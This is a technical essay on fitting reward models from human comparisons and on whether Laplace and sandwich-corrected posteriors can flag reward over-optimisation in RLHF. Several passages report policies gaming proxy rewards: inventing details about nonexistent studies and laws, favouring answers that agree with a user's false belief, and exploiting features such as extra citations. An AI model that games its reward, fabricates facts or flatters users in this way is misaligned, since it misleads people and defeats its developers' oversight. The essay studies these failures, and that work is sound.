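# Sandwich-corrected Laplace posteriors for reward models, and whether they detect over-optimisation

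## Reward models, over-optimisation and the case for error bars

A reward model is a statistical model of human preference. It takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers fit reward models to records of human choices, then use the scores to train a language model or to select among its answers. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

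The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people prefer. A language model trained to raise it (a policy) can learn to give answers that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this over-optimisation, where the score, or proxy reward, keeps rising while people's true preference for the answers stalls or falls.

One response to over-optimisation is to put an error bar on each score and distrust high scores with wide error bars. A Laplace posterior can provide these error bars for a large model with little computation. The sandwich covariance corrects the posterior when the model is wrong, as models of human preferences probably always are.

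### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people can compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one. An annotator therefore sees a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

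P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If r(y) is 1.5 and r(y′) is 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the model gives y a 75% chance of beating y′. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example it is 0.29 if the annotator picks y and 1.39 if they pick y′, so surprising picks affect the parameters more. Liu and colleagues explain that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with a single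 numerical output and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to both rewards, giving 11.5 and 10.4, leaves the probability at 75%. Comparisons therefore identify reward differences but leave the absolute level arbitrary. The level can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the fit, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. An error bar on a single answer's reward is meaningful only if the reward is measured from a stated reference.

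### Two ways of optimising against it

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift, and the quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

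where π is the policy under training, π_ref is the policy before training and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone. It draws n answers from the starting policy, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. A larger n pushes harder on the reward model, and the usual measure of that pressure is

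log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 nats, so about sixty times as many samples produce roughly three times the optimisation pressure.

This expression is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy, though many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample to exactness is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest single answer is far below 1, a condition that long free-form answers usually meet and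 one-word answers do not.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Testing whether true preference follows the proxy would require many fresh human judgements at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold reward throughout.

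Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves described the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Under the best-of-n curve, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and found that it still fit. They also warned against comparing KL divergences between methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

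Gao and colleagues concluded that gold reward falls mostly because the proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, where a trait that used to go with quality no longer does. Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both with normal distributions, then selecting on the proxy selects partly on noise. The gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy, by half a point per point if the gold reward and the noise have equal variance.

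These experiments used GPT-3-generation models, but later work has found much of the same pattern. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar trends in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The pattern also appears when performance is measured by correct answers instead of a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

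Later work has also shown that the true reward does not always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same constant. This proxy still ranks every pair of answers correctly, so selecting answers with it does no damage. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation reaches. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows theoretically that errors among the highest-reward answers matter most, and that a proxy that misjudges those answers can look acceptable at small KL divergence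 but collapse at large KL divergence.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the test with recent open models and found that gold reward mostly stopped improving rather than falling. Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain from reinforcement learning was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. This is consistent with the earlier work of Gao and colleagues, who ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and found that adding one acted like stopping early. The plateau is still over-optimisation, and it is harder to notice than a fall.

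Accuracy on held-out comparisons also does not settle whether a reward model is safe to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges and rated the results with a larger gold judge. A judge that agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% agreement. Some policies also declined after a peak. One policy's gold Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, fell from 803 to 501.

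Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they found no clean law for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) re-examined the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold gain that any n could reach grew like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the broad finding that returns to extra comparisons diminish quickly. Wang and colleagues saw a related improvement under best-of-64, where the share of proxy gain not matched by gold gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000. Collecting new feedback on the policy's current answers also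 helps, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round of retraining brings less improvement than the one before.

### How a reward model can be wrong about people

The trouble, then, comes partly from too few comparisons and partly from misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities. Misspecification has several sources.

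- Annotators differ: if half of them like long answers and half like short ones, one score per answer describes neither half, and the average of two logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve.
- Choices can be intransitive: a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).
- Features can be missing: neither of the proxies that Wang and colleagues optimised against could verify facts, and policies trained on one of them made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning.
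- The link function, which turns reward differences into probabilities, may not fit: in the 2022 test bed the answer with the higher gold score always won, however small the margin, so the true link was a step where the Bradley-Terry model has a smooth curve.

Some later test beds modify that step by adding errors to the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) includes runs with 25% and 35% label noise. Randomly flipping labels at a fixed rate still does not match the logistic curve, under which labels are often wrong when two responses have similar rewards and almost never wrong when the rewards are far apart.

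### A posterior in one dimension

A posterior distribution describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data. Bayes's rule produces it by multiplying the prior, which is how plausible each value was beforehand, by the probability of the data under that value. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a model with millions of weights.

The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution. Picture the logarithm of the posterior for a single parameter w as a hill. The fitted value ŵ is the summit. Near the summit almost any smooth hill looks like a parabola, and a parabola on the log scale is a normal distribution:

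log p(w) ≈ log p(ŵ) − ½c(w − ŵ)², so that w is approximately normal with mean ŵ and variance 1/c.

The number c is the curvature, which measures how sharply the hill bends at the top. If it bends sharply, nearby values fit the data much worse, so the error bar is narrow.

A simple reward model adds w to an answer's reward for each source it cites. Annotators compare 100 pairs of answers that are alike except that one cites a single source and the other cites none. They pick the answer with the source 75 times. The best fit solves σ(w) = 0.75, which gives ŵ = 1.10. The curvature of the logistic loss at ŵ is 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75, so with a flat prior the Laplace posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√18.75, or 0.23. Four times as many comparisons with the same split would halve the standard deviation.

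A policy might learn to add citations and write an answer with ten of them. That answer's reward, relative to an answer with none, would be 11.0 with a standard deviation of 2.3, ten times the standard deviation for a single citation. The error bar is wider because the reward model's training data include no judgments of such an answer.

Error bars on rewards might reveal over-optimisation. Optimisation moves towards unusual answers, where the comparisons constrain the reward least, so the posterior should widen where the policy begins to exploit the proxy. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning to build a Laplace posterior for a neural reward model in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their example of an answer it should catch is a heavily optimised reply that ends up repeating "quality and quality", with a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. Yu and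 colleagues describe best-of-n similarly, saying that as n grows, selection finds atypical answers that score highly through accidental correlations.

If people in the citation example value the first source but are indifferent to the other nine, the true reward of the ten-citation answer is 1.1, and the model overstates it by 9.9. With 10,000 comparisons of the same kind instead of 100, the standard deviation on that answer shrinks from 2.3 to 0.23, but the overstatement stays at 9.9. The posterior measures estimation error, the gap between the fitted reward and the best-fitting reward that unlimited comparisons of the same kind would produce. The gap between that best-fitting reward and true preference is approximation error, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. Exploits can also look like ordinary answers, which often contain confident detail, so a reward model that cannot distinguish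 true detail from false may well give an answer with invented detail a high score and a narrow error bar.

An ordinary posterior can misstate even the estimation error, because its width comes from the curvature alone. That width matches how much the fitted parameters would vary across fresh sets of comparisons only if the model's preference probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the actual variation can be larger or smaller. The sandwich covariance corrects the width by combining the curvature with the variance of the loss gradients across comparisons, but it does not correct the approximation error.

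## What a reward posterior describes when the model is wrong

The citation example has one parameter and gives correct preference probabilities for every pair in its training data, but a real reward model has many parameters and is misspecified. Its fitted parameters still converge as comparisons accumulate, and a posterior still narrows around them. The meaning of the error bars depends on the values to which the parameters converge.

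### The best-fitting parameter

Let θ stand for all the parameters of the reward model. For a comparison between answers y and y′, write

- Δ = r_θ(y) − r_θ(y′) for the reward difference,
- p = σ(Δ) for the model's probability that y wins,
- q for the true probability that an annotator picks y.

The expected loss on this pair is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. But the same θ determines p for every pair, and under misspecification no θ gives p = q on all of them. The best-fitting parameter, θ*, which econometricians call the pseudo-true parameter, minimises the expected loss averaged over the distribution of training comparisons.

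At θ* the average slope of the loss is zero, so

E[(p − q)∇Δ] = 0.

The vector ∇Δ gives the change in the reward difference per unit change in each parameter, and E averages over training comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇Δ is the difference between the two answers' features. The condition then requires the errors p − q to cancel for every feature, with overestimates on some pairs offsetting underestimates on others.

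In the citation example, people value only the first source, but the reward model adds w for each one. Half of the training comparisons now put one source against none, and the other half put three against none. The true q is 0.75 in both cases. Matching it would take w = 1.10 for the one-source pairs and w = 0.37 for the three-source pairs. The best single value is w = 0.454, which gives p = 0.61 for the one-source pairs and p = 0.80 for the three-source pairs. More comparisons in the same proportions bring the fitted w closer to 0.454, which is wrong for both kinds of pair.

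A unique, finite θ* does not always exist. Comparisons identify only reward differences, so the model needs a fixed reference level for θ* to be unique. Gao and colleagues' gold labels are noise-free, so every q is 0 or 1. A proxy flexible enough to order every training pair correctly can then keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards. In that case the loss has no minimum, and the scale of the rewards depends on regularisation or on when training stops.

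### Curvature and gradient variance

The error bars around θ* depend on the first and second derivatives of the loss. Let t be 1 if the annotator picks y and 0 otherwise. For one comparison,

gradient = (p − t)∇Δ,

second derivative = p(1 − p)∇Δ∇Δᵀ + (p − t)∇²Δ.

The product ∇Δ∇Δᵀ is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and ∇²Δ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward difference. Averaging over labels replaces t by q in the second derivative. Averaging over comparisons, with everything evaluated at θ*, then gives the loss curvature H:

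H = F + E[(p − q)∇²Δ], where F = E[p(1 − p)∇Δ∇Δᵀ].

F is the Fisher information, the curvature that would result if the model's own probabilities were true. The gradient variance J is the covariance of the per-comparison gradients. Their mean at θ* is zero, so J is the average of (t − p)²∇Δ∇Δᵀ. For a fixed pair, (t − p)² equals (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Its mean is therefore

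q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p),

and so

J = F + E[(q − p)(1 − 2p)∇Δ∇Δᵀ].

If p = q on every training pair, both extra terms vanish and F, H and J are the same matrix.

### Two different widths

The classical Bernstein-von Mises theorem justifies reading a posterior as an error bar. In a smooth, correct model with plenty of data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution around the fitted parameters, and a region holding 95% of it contains the true parameters in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the model is wrong. With M comparisons, the posterior approaches

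a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹/M,

where θ̂ is the fitted parameter. It narrows around θ*. But across repeated samples of comparisons, θ̂ itself varies around θ* with covariance

H⁻¹JH⁻¹/M.

This is the sandwich covariance, with J as the filling between two slices of H⁻¹.

A short calculation shows why they differ. The logarithm of the posterior is −M times the average loss, plus a prior term that matters less as M grows. Its curvature is about M × H, so the posterior covariance is about H⁻¹/M. The fitted parameter θ̂ makes the average gradient zero. When θ̂ is near θ*, the average gradient at θ̂ is roughly ḡ + H(θ̂ − θ*), where ḡ is the average gradient at θ*. Setting this to zero gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ. Since ḡ averages M independent gradients, its covariance is J/M, and multiplying by H⁻¹ on both sides gives the sandwich, H⁻¹JH⁻¹/M.

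Bayes's rule gives the covariance H⁻¹/M when applied to a misspecified reward model, and the sandwich is a correction added afterwards. Discussions of "sandwich posteriors" easily blur this distinction.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the posterior has the wrong width. The model assumes that the M measurements have variance 1, but the true variance is σ². The 95% posterior interval for the mean has half-width 1.96/√M when it should have 1.96σ/√M. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If σ is 0.5, it contains it more than 99.9% of the time.

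The theorem assumes independent comparisons, a fixed number of parameters, a unique θ* with positive-definite H, and a prior that gives some weight to the neighbourhood of θ*. Weighted sums of bounded features meet its smoothness conditions because the gradient is never longer than the feature difference. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, proved a version with weaker conditions that also covers dependent observations, and the two covariances still differ. A network with more weights than comparisons meets neither set of conditions as it stands, so using these matrices for a full network relies on approximations.

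In the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, Bochkina (2022) notes that the sandwich covariance is the lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators of θ* when the true model is unknown. Error bars narrower than the sandwich's therefore do not come from using the comparisons more efficiently.

### When the correction widens an error bar

The simplest case is a linear reward head, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the outputs of a frozen language model. ∇²Δ is then zero, so H equals F however wrong the model is. Only J can differ from them, and the sign of (q − p)(1 − 2p) determines whether it is larger or smaller.

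That product is positive when the model is overconfident, meaning that p is on the opposite side of one half from q, or on the same side but further from one half than q. It is negative when the model is underconfident. The table compares the label variance the model assumes with the average squared gap between label and prediction.

| Model's p | True q | Assumed variance, p(1 − p) | Actual mean of (t − p)² | Ratio |
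|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 2.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model gives two answers equal rewards although 90% of people prefer one of them. This serious error leaves J unchanged because, at p = 0.5, the squared gap is 0.25 whichever answer wins, which equals its expected value under the model.

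When gold labels are noise-free, q is 0 or 1, and the model is underconfident on every pair it orders correctly. Those pairs narrow the sandwich error bars, while the pairs it orders wrongly widen them. On such labels, the sandwich error bars could therefore be narrower than the uncorrected ones, even though the link function is wrong.

An error bar on a particular answer depends only on some of these pairs. Let g be the feature difference between that answer and a reference answer. With a linear head, the sandwich variance of the answer's reward exceeds the plain variance by

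E[(q − p)(1 − 2p)(gᵀF⁻¹∇Δ)²]/M.

The squared factor measures how strongly a training pair influences the estimate for this answer. The correction therefore widens the error bar if the model is overconfident on the most influential pairs and narrows it if the model is underconfident on them, while overconfidence on unrelated pairs has no effect.

In the mixed citation data, the actual rate is 0.75 for both kinds of pair. The model is underconfident on one-source pairs, where it predicts 0.61, and overconfident on three-source pairs, where it predicts 0.80. A three-source pair has three times the feature difference, so it counts nine times as much in F and J. The overconfident pairs therefore outweigh the underconfident ones. J (0.957) is larger than F (0.849), so the sandwich standard deviation is 6% larger than the plain one.

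The correction changes nothing if p = q on every training pair. This is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. A model can be right on average over the pairs to which it gives 80%, yet overestimate q on those with large feature differences and underestimate it on the others, in which case J differs from F.

With one independent label per comparison, disagreement among annotators is not an extra source of variance that the sandwich would detect. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one. A label from a randomly chosen annotator then has the same distribution as a label from a population in which everyone picks the shorter answer with probability 0.6. The mean of a yes-or-no variable determines its variance, so disagreement affects J only by making q differ from p. When one annotator gives several labels, that person's tastes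 make the gradients correlated. J then has to include the covariances between those gradients, and a formula that treats every label as independent usually makes the error bars too narrow.

### Whether to replace the posterior

Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, gives a decision-theoretic argument for the correction. A decision-maker uses the posterior to choose an action and then incurs a loss that depends on θ*. The average loss over repeated samples is called the frequentist risk. In large samples, this risk is generally lower when the decision-maker replaces the ordinary posterior with a normal distribution that is centred on the fitted parameters and has the sandwich covariance.

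Suppose a developer needs a cautious score for an answer, and pays 5 cents for each unit the score is below the best-fitting reward and 95 cents for each unit it is above. The best score is the fifth percentile of the reward's distribution. Compared with using the right width, the developer's average cost is about 52% higher if the posterior standard deviation is half what it should be and about 60% higher if it is twice what it should be, and the sandwich correction removes both increases.

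The sandwich correction matters when the width of the posterior affects the decision, as with a lower bound, a penalty for uncertainty or an alarm threshold. It does not help when the developer wants a single estimate under squared-error loss, because the best estimate is the posterior's centre, which is the same with or without the correction. Training a policy on the average reward is a case of this kind. The result also assumes that there are enough comparisons for the normal approximation to hold and for J to be estimated well, and that the decision-maker's losses depend on θ*.

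Some Bayesians object to the sandwich correction. A posterior should express what the observed comparisons imply, given a prior and a model, but frequentist risk averages over comparisons that nobody collected. Updating this reward model by Bayes's rule also does not produce the sandwich. Someone who distrusts the model's probabilities could write a better model instead. *Bayesian inference with misspecified models* (Walker, 2013) defends the ordinary Bayes update for a misspecified model, provided that one first identifies the parameter values of interest.

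Two methods partly answer the objection. The first treats the fitted parameters as a noisy measurement of θ*, with the sandwich as the noise covariance, and combines that measurement with a prior. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) reports a small simulation of a regression with unequal noise, in which accurate prior information made the intervals more accurate and better calibrated. The second puts a prior on the whole distribution of comparisons instead of on the reward parameters. The Bayesian bootstrap does this by refitting the model many times with random weights on the comparisons, and in large samples its spread matches the sandwich.

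An over-optimisation warning should be based on how far a score would have moved if annotators had labelled a different batch of comparisons. The sandwich covariance estimates this variation under repeated sampling. The Bayesian objection is therefore more to the word "posterior" than to the use of the error bar.

A more damaging objection is that θ* may not be a quantity anyone cares about. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) notes that valid standard errors for a pseudo-true value don't establish how that value relates to the quantities of interest. It quotes Halbert White's warning, in his 1982 paper on misspecified models, that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". The statistician David Freedman later made the same point. In *Comment*, a reply to advocates of the sandwich, Davison, Koch and Koh (2019) dispute both the choice of target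 and the case for the correction when misspecification is moderate. An estimate of J is itself noisy, so when the model is nearly right the correction can add more error than it removes.

### Estimation error and approximation error

For reward models, the weakness of θ* as a target shows up in the score of a single answer. Measure all rewards from the same reference answer, and let r̂, r* and r_true be the fitted, best-fitting and true rewards of an answer that the policy writes. Then

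r̂ − r_true = (r̂ − r*) + (r* − r_true).

The first bracket is estimation error and the second is approximation error. The plain covariance and the sandwich both estimate the typical size of the first, but neither measures the second. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) divides error the same way for regression in general.

With the mixed citation data, the best-fitting reward of a ten-source answer is 4.54 and its true reward is 1.10, so the approximation error is 3.44. With 100 comparisons, the standard deviation of the fitted reward is 1.09 by the plain formula and 1.15 by the sandwich. With 10,000 comparisons, these fall to 0.109 and 0.115, but the approximation error is still 3.44. The sandwich correction rightly increases the standard deviation, but by far too little to reveal the approximation error.

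With the original one-source pairs, J equals F, so the sandwich error bar is the same as the plain one, even though the approximation error for the ten-source answer is 9.9. Only misfit on the training pairs affects the sandwich, and even that enters as a source of sampling variation that shrinks as M grows.

If preferences are cyclic, no true reward exists, so the subtraction above is undefined. The difference between q and the fitted probability that one answer beats another still splits into an estimation part and an approximation part. Both covariances describe only the estimation part.

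### A different policy, a different best fit

The best-fitting parameter is an average over training comparisons, so it depends on which comparisons the developers collected. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) develops this point for linear regression. When a straight line approximates a curve, the best slope depends on where the data lie along the curve, so an analyst can no longer treat the inputs as fixed. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the argument to other kinds of regression, including the logistic regression behind the Bradley-Terry model.

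The citation model behaves the same way. People's preferences are identical in every row of this table, and only the choice of pairs changes.

| Training comparisons | Best-fitting w | Reward of a ten-source answer (true value 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One source against none | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| Half one against none, half three against none | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Three sources against none | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Ten sources against none | 0.11 | 1.1 |

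A policy that learns to add citations moves from answers like those in the first row towards those in the last. For the policy's own answers, θ* would be 0.11. The error bars from the original comparisons describe how far the estimate may be from 1.10, and no covariance around that value indicates where the new θ* lies.

New comparisons of the policy's answers change the fit, which helps explain why collecting feedback during training is useful, but they do not repair the model. After a refit on the last row alone, the model assigns the correct value to a ten-source answer but gives the first source a tenth of its true value. Optimising a policy against the refitted model exposes it to a different set of errors.

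*Models as Approximations II* defines a quantity as well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of inputs. By this definition w is misspecified, since it changes by a factor of ten in the table.

Buja and colleagues also divide sampling variability into a part that comes from noise in the responses and a part that comes from the random choice of inputs interacting with misspecification. For the Bradley-Terry loss the division is exact:

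J = E[q(1 − q)∇Δ∇Δᵀ] + E[(q − p)²∇Δ∇Δᵀ].

The first term comes from annotators' labels, and the second comes from which pairs are sampled. A sample with more three-source pairs gives a lower w, even if every label is exactly as expected. In a gold-model experiment without label noise, q(1 − q) is zero for every pair, so J equals the second term. The fitted reward model still varies from sample to sample, but only because the training pairs differ.

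### A best fit that reverses a preference

A misspecified model can get the sign of a reward difference wrong, as well as its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study whether learned rewards favour answers that agree with a user's false belief over answers that correct it. For a given prompt, they average the true log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, this average equals the difference between the two groups' mean rewards, so they have the same sign.

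Their counterexample shows that the signs can differ when the model is wrong. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. The starting policy produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the training pairs are drawn independently from it. The best-fitting rewards are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281, and the last column shows the fitted probabilities they imply.

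| Comparison | True probability | Best-fitting probability |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 49.1% | 42.6% |
| a beats c | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| a beats d | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| b beats c | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| b beats d | 98.0% | 57.6% |
| c beats d | 5.6% | 60.5% |

The true average log-odds are +0.316 in favour of agreeing, but the best fit gives the agreeing answers a mean reward 0.066 lower than the correcting ones.

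The preferences are circular because b nearly always beats d, d nearly always beats c, and c usually beats b. No set of rewards can reproduce that, so the fit is weighted towards the most common pairs. Almost half of all comparisons between different answers are between b and c. Answer d is rare, and the fit ranks c above d, although d beats c 94% of the time. A policy that wrote d more often would produce different training pairs and a different θ*.

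The example is narrow. The agreeing answers win only 48.4% of the mixed comparisons, so the fit agrees with a simple count of wins. It contradicts the average log-odds, but b's near-certain win over d raises that average. Shapira and colleagues also prove that a positive average carries over to the rewards if it is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. Here that error is about 17 percentage points, far too large for the guarantee to apply.

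Neither posterior would give a warning. The fitted probabilities are all fairly close to one half, where misfit hardly affects J. For the gap between the two groups, the sandwich standard deviation is about 3% smaller than the plain one. After roughly 4,600 comparisons between different answers, the best-fitting gap of −0.066 would be two standard deviations below zero, and further comparisons would make its sign look even more certain.

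## Estimating the covariance for a neural reward model

The plain posterior requires the loss curvature H, and the sandwich also requires the gradient variance J. Each is a single number in the citation example, but a matrix with 49 quintillion entries in a reward model with 7 billion weights. Anyone computing error bars for such a model therefore has to restrict the posterior to a small part of the network and approximate the rest. These choices can change the width of the error bars more than the sandwich correction does.

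### The procedure

The estimate starts from a trained reward model and the M comparisons used to train it. For comparison i, let p_i be the model's probability that the first answer wins, and let t_i be 1 if the annotator picked that answer and 0 otherwise.

1. Choose the d parameters that will get a posterior, and hold the others at their fitted values.
2. For each comparison, compute z_i, the gradient of the reward difference with respect to those d parameters. For a linear last layer, z_i is the difference between the two answers' features.
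3. Compute the curvature and add the prior precision Λ, which is the inverse covariance of the prior: A = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)z_i z_iᵀ + Λ.
4. Compute the loss gradients (p_i − t_i)z_i and subtract their mean. Add up the results within each cluster of dependent comparisons to get one vector u_k per cluster, then compute B = Σ u_k u_kᵀ.
5. Form the sandwich, C = A⁻¹BA⁻¹.
6. Linearise the network, which means treating each reward as a straight-line function of the parameters near their fitted values. For an answer y and a reference answer y₀, compute g = ∇r(y) − ∇r(y₀).
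7. Read off gᵀCg, the variance of the reward difference between y and y₀. The plain Laplace variance is gᵀA⁻¹g.

A and B are sums over comparisons, so with a linear last layer and a weak prior they are close to M × H and M × J, and C is close to H⁻¹JH⁻¹/M. The mean gradient in step 4 is zero at an exact minimum of the loss, but a prior or early stopping leaves it slightly nonzero.

To check a few answers, the developer can solve for v = A⁻¹g and sum (u_kᵀv)² over the clusters, without forming B. Each u_kᵀv is roughly how much the reward difference would change if the developer deleted cluster k and refitted the model. Sorting the squares shows which comparisons contribute most to a wide error bar.

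Published posteriors for reward models generally use the inverse of A as the covariance, without the sandwich correction. Yang and colleagues did this for low-rank adapters, and Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, did it for a last layer. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) comes closer to the correction, because it writes the variance of a neural reward as a gradient times a general parameter covariance times the gradient. It uses this formula to argue for a training method that shrinks the covariance, and it sets the bias to zero, assuming the model has enough capacity. No well-known paper appears to have computed a sandwich covariance for a neural reward model, though a lesser-known one may have. The evidence on how well the correction works comes from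 other kinds of model.

### Which parameters get a posterior

Cercola and colleagues give three reasons for not computing the curvature for the full network. Computing it takes a pass over all the comparisons, storing it takes space that grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the resulting matrix may have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse is not a covariance. They computed the exact curvature only for the last layer, which had about 512 parameters. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, used a last layer with 2,048 features and 42,306 comparisons. The table shows the computation and storage required for 42,306 comparisons at four bytes per number.

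| Parameters with a posterior | d | Storage for A | Storage for all gradients | Operations to invert A (d³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 200 | 0.16 MB | 34 MB | 8 million |
| Last layer, small model | 512 | 1 MB | 87 MB | 130 million |
| Last layer, larger model | 2,048 | 17 MB | 350 MB | 9 billion |
| Low-rank adapters | 4.2 million | 70 TB | 710 GB | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| All weights | 7 billion | 200 million TB | 1,200 TB | 3 × 10²⁹ |

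A last-layer covariance takes little compute to estimate or use. Most of the computation is running the network once on every training answer to get its features. Scoring a new answer already produces its features, so the variance adds only about 4 million multiplications when d is 2,048, far fewer than a billion-parameter model needs to process a single token.

Treating everything below the last layer as known makes the covariance easier to estimate. Cercola and colleagues trained about 6 million weights on the comparisons but computed a posterior for only about 512 of them, so their error bars leave out most of the changes that another batch of comparisons might have made to the model. They used the posterior to choose which pairs of answers to label next. With 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 56.1% to 59.7%, averaged over three runs. With 3,500, it rose from 54.9%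 to 63.5% in a single run. These results are weak evidence about the error bars, because the best setting in the larger experiment did not use the posterior variance to choose the second answer of each pair.

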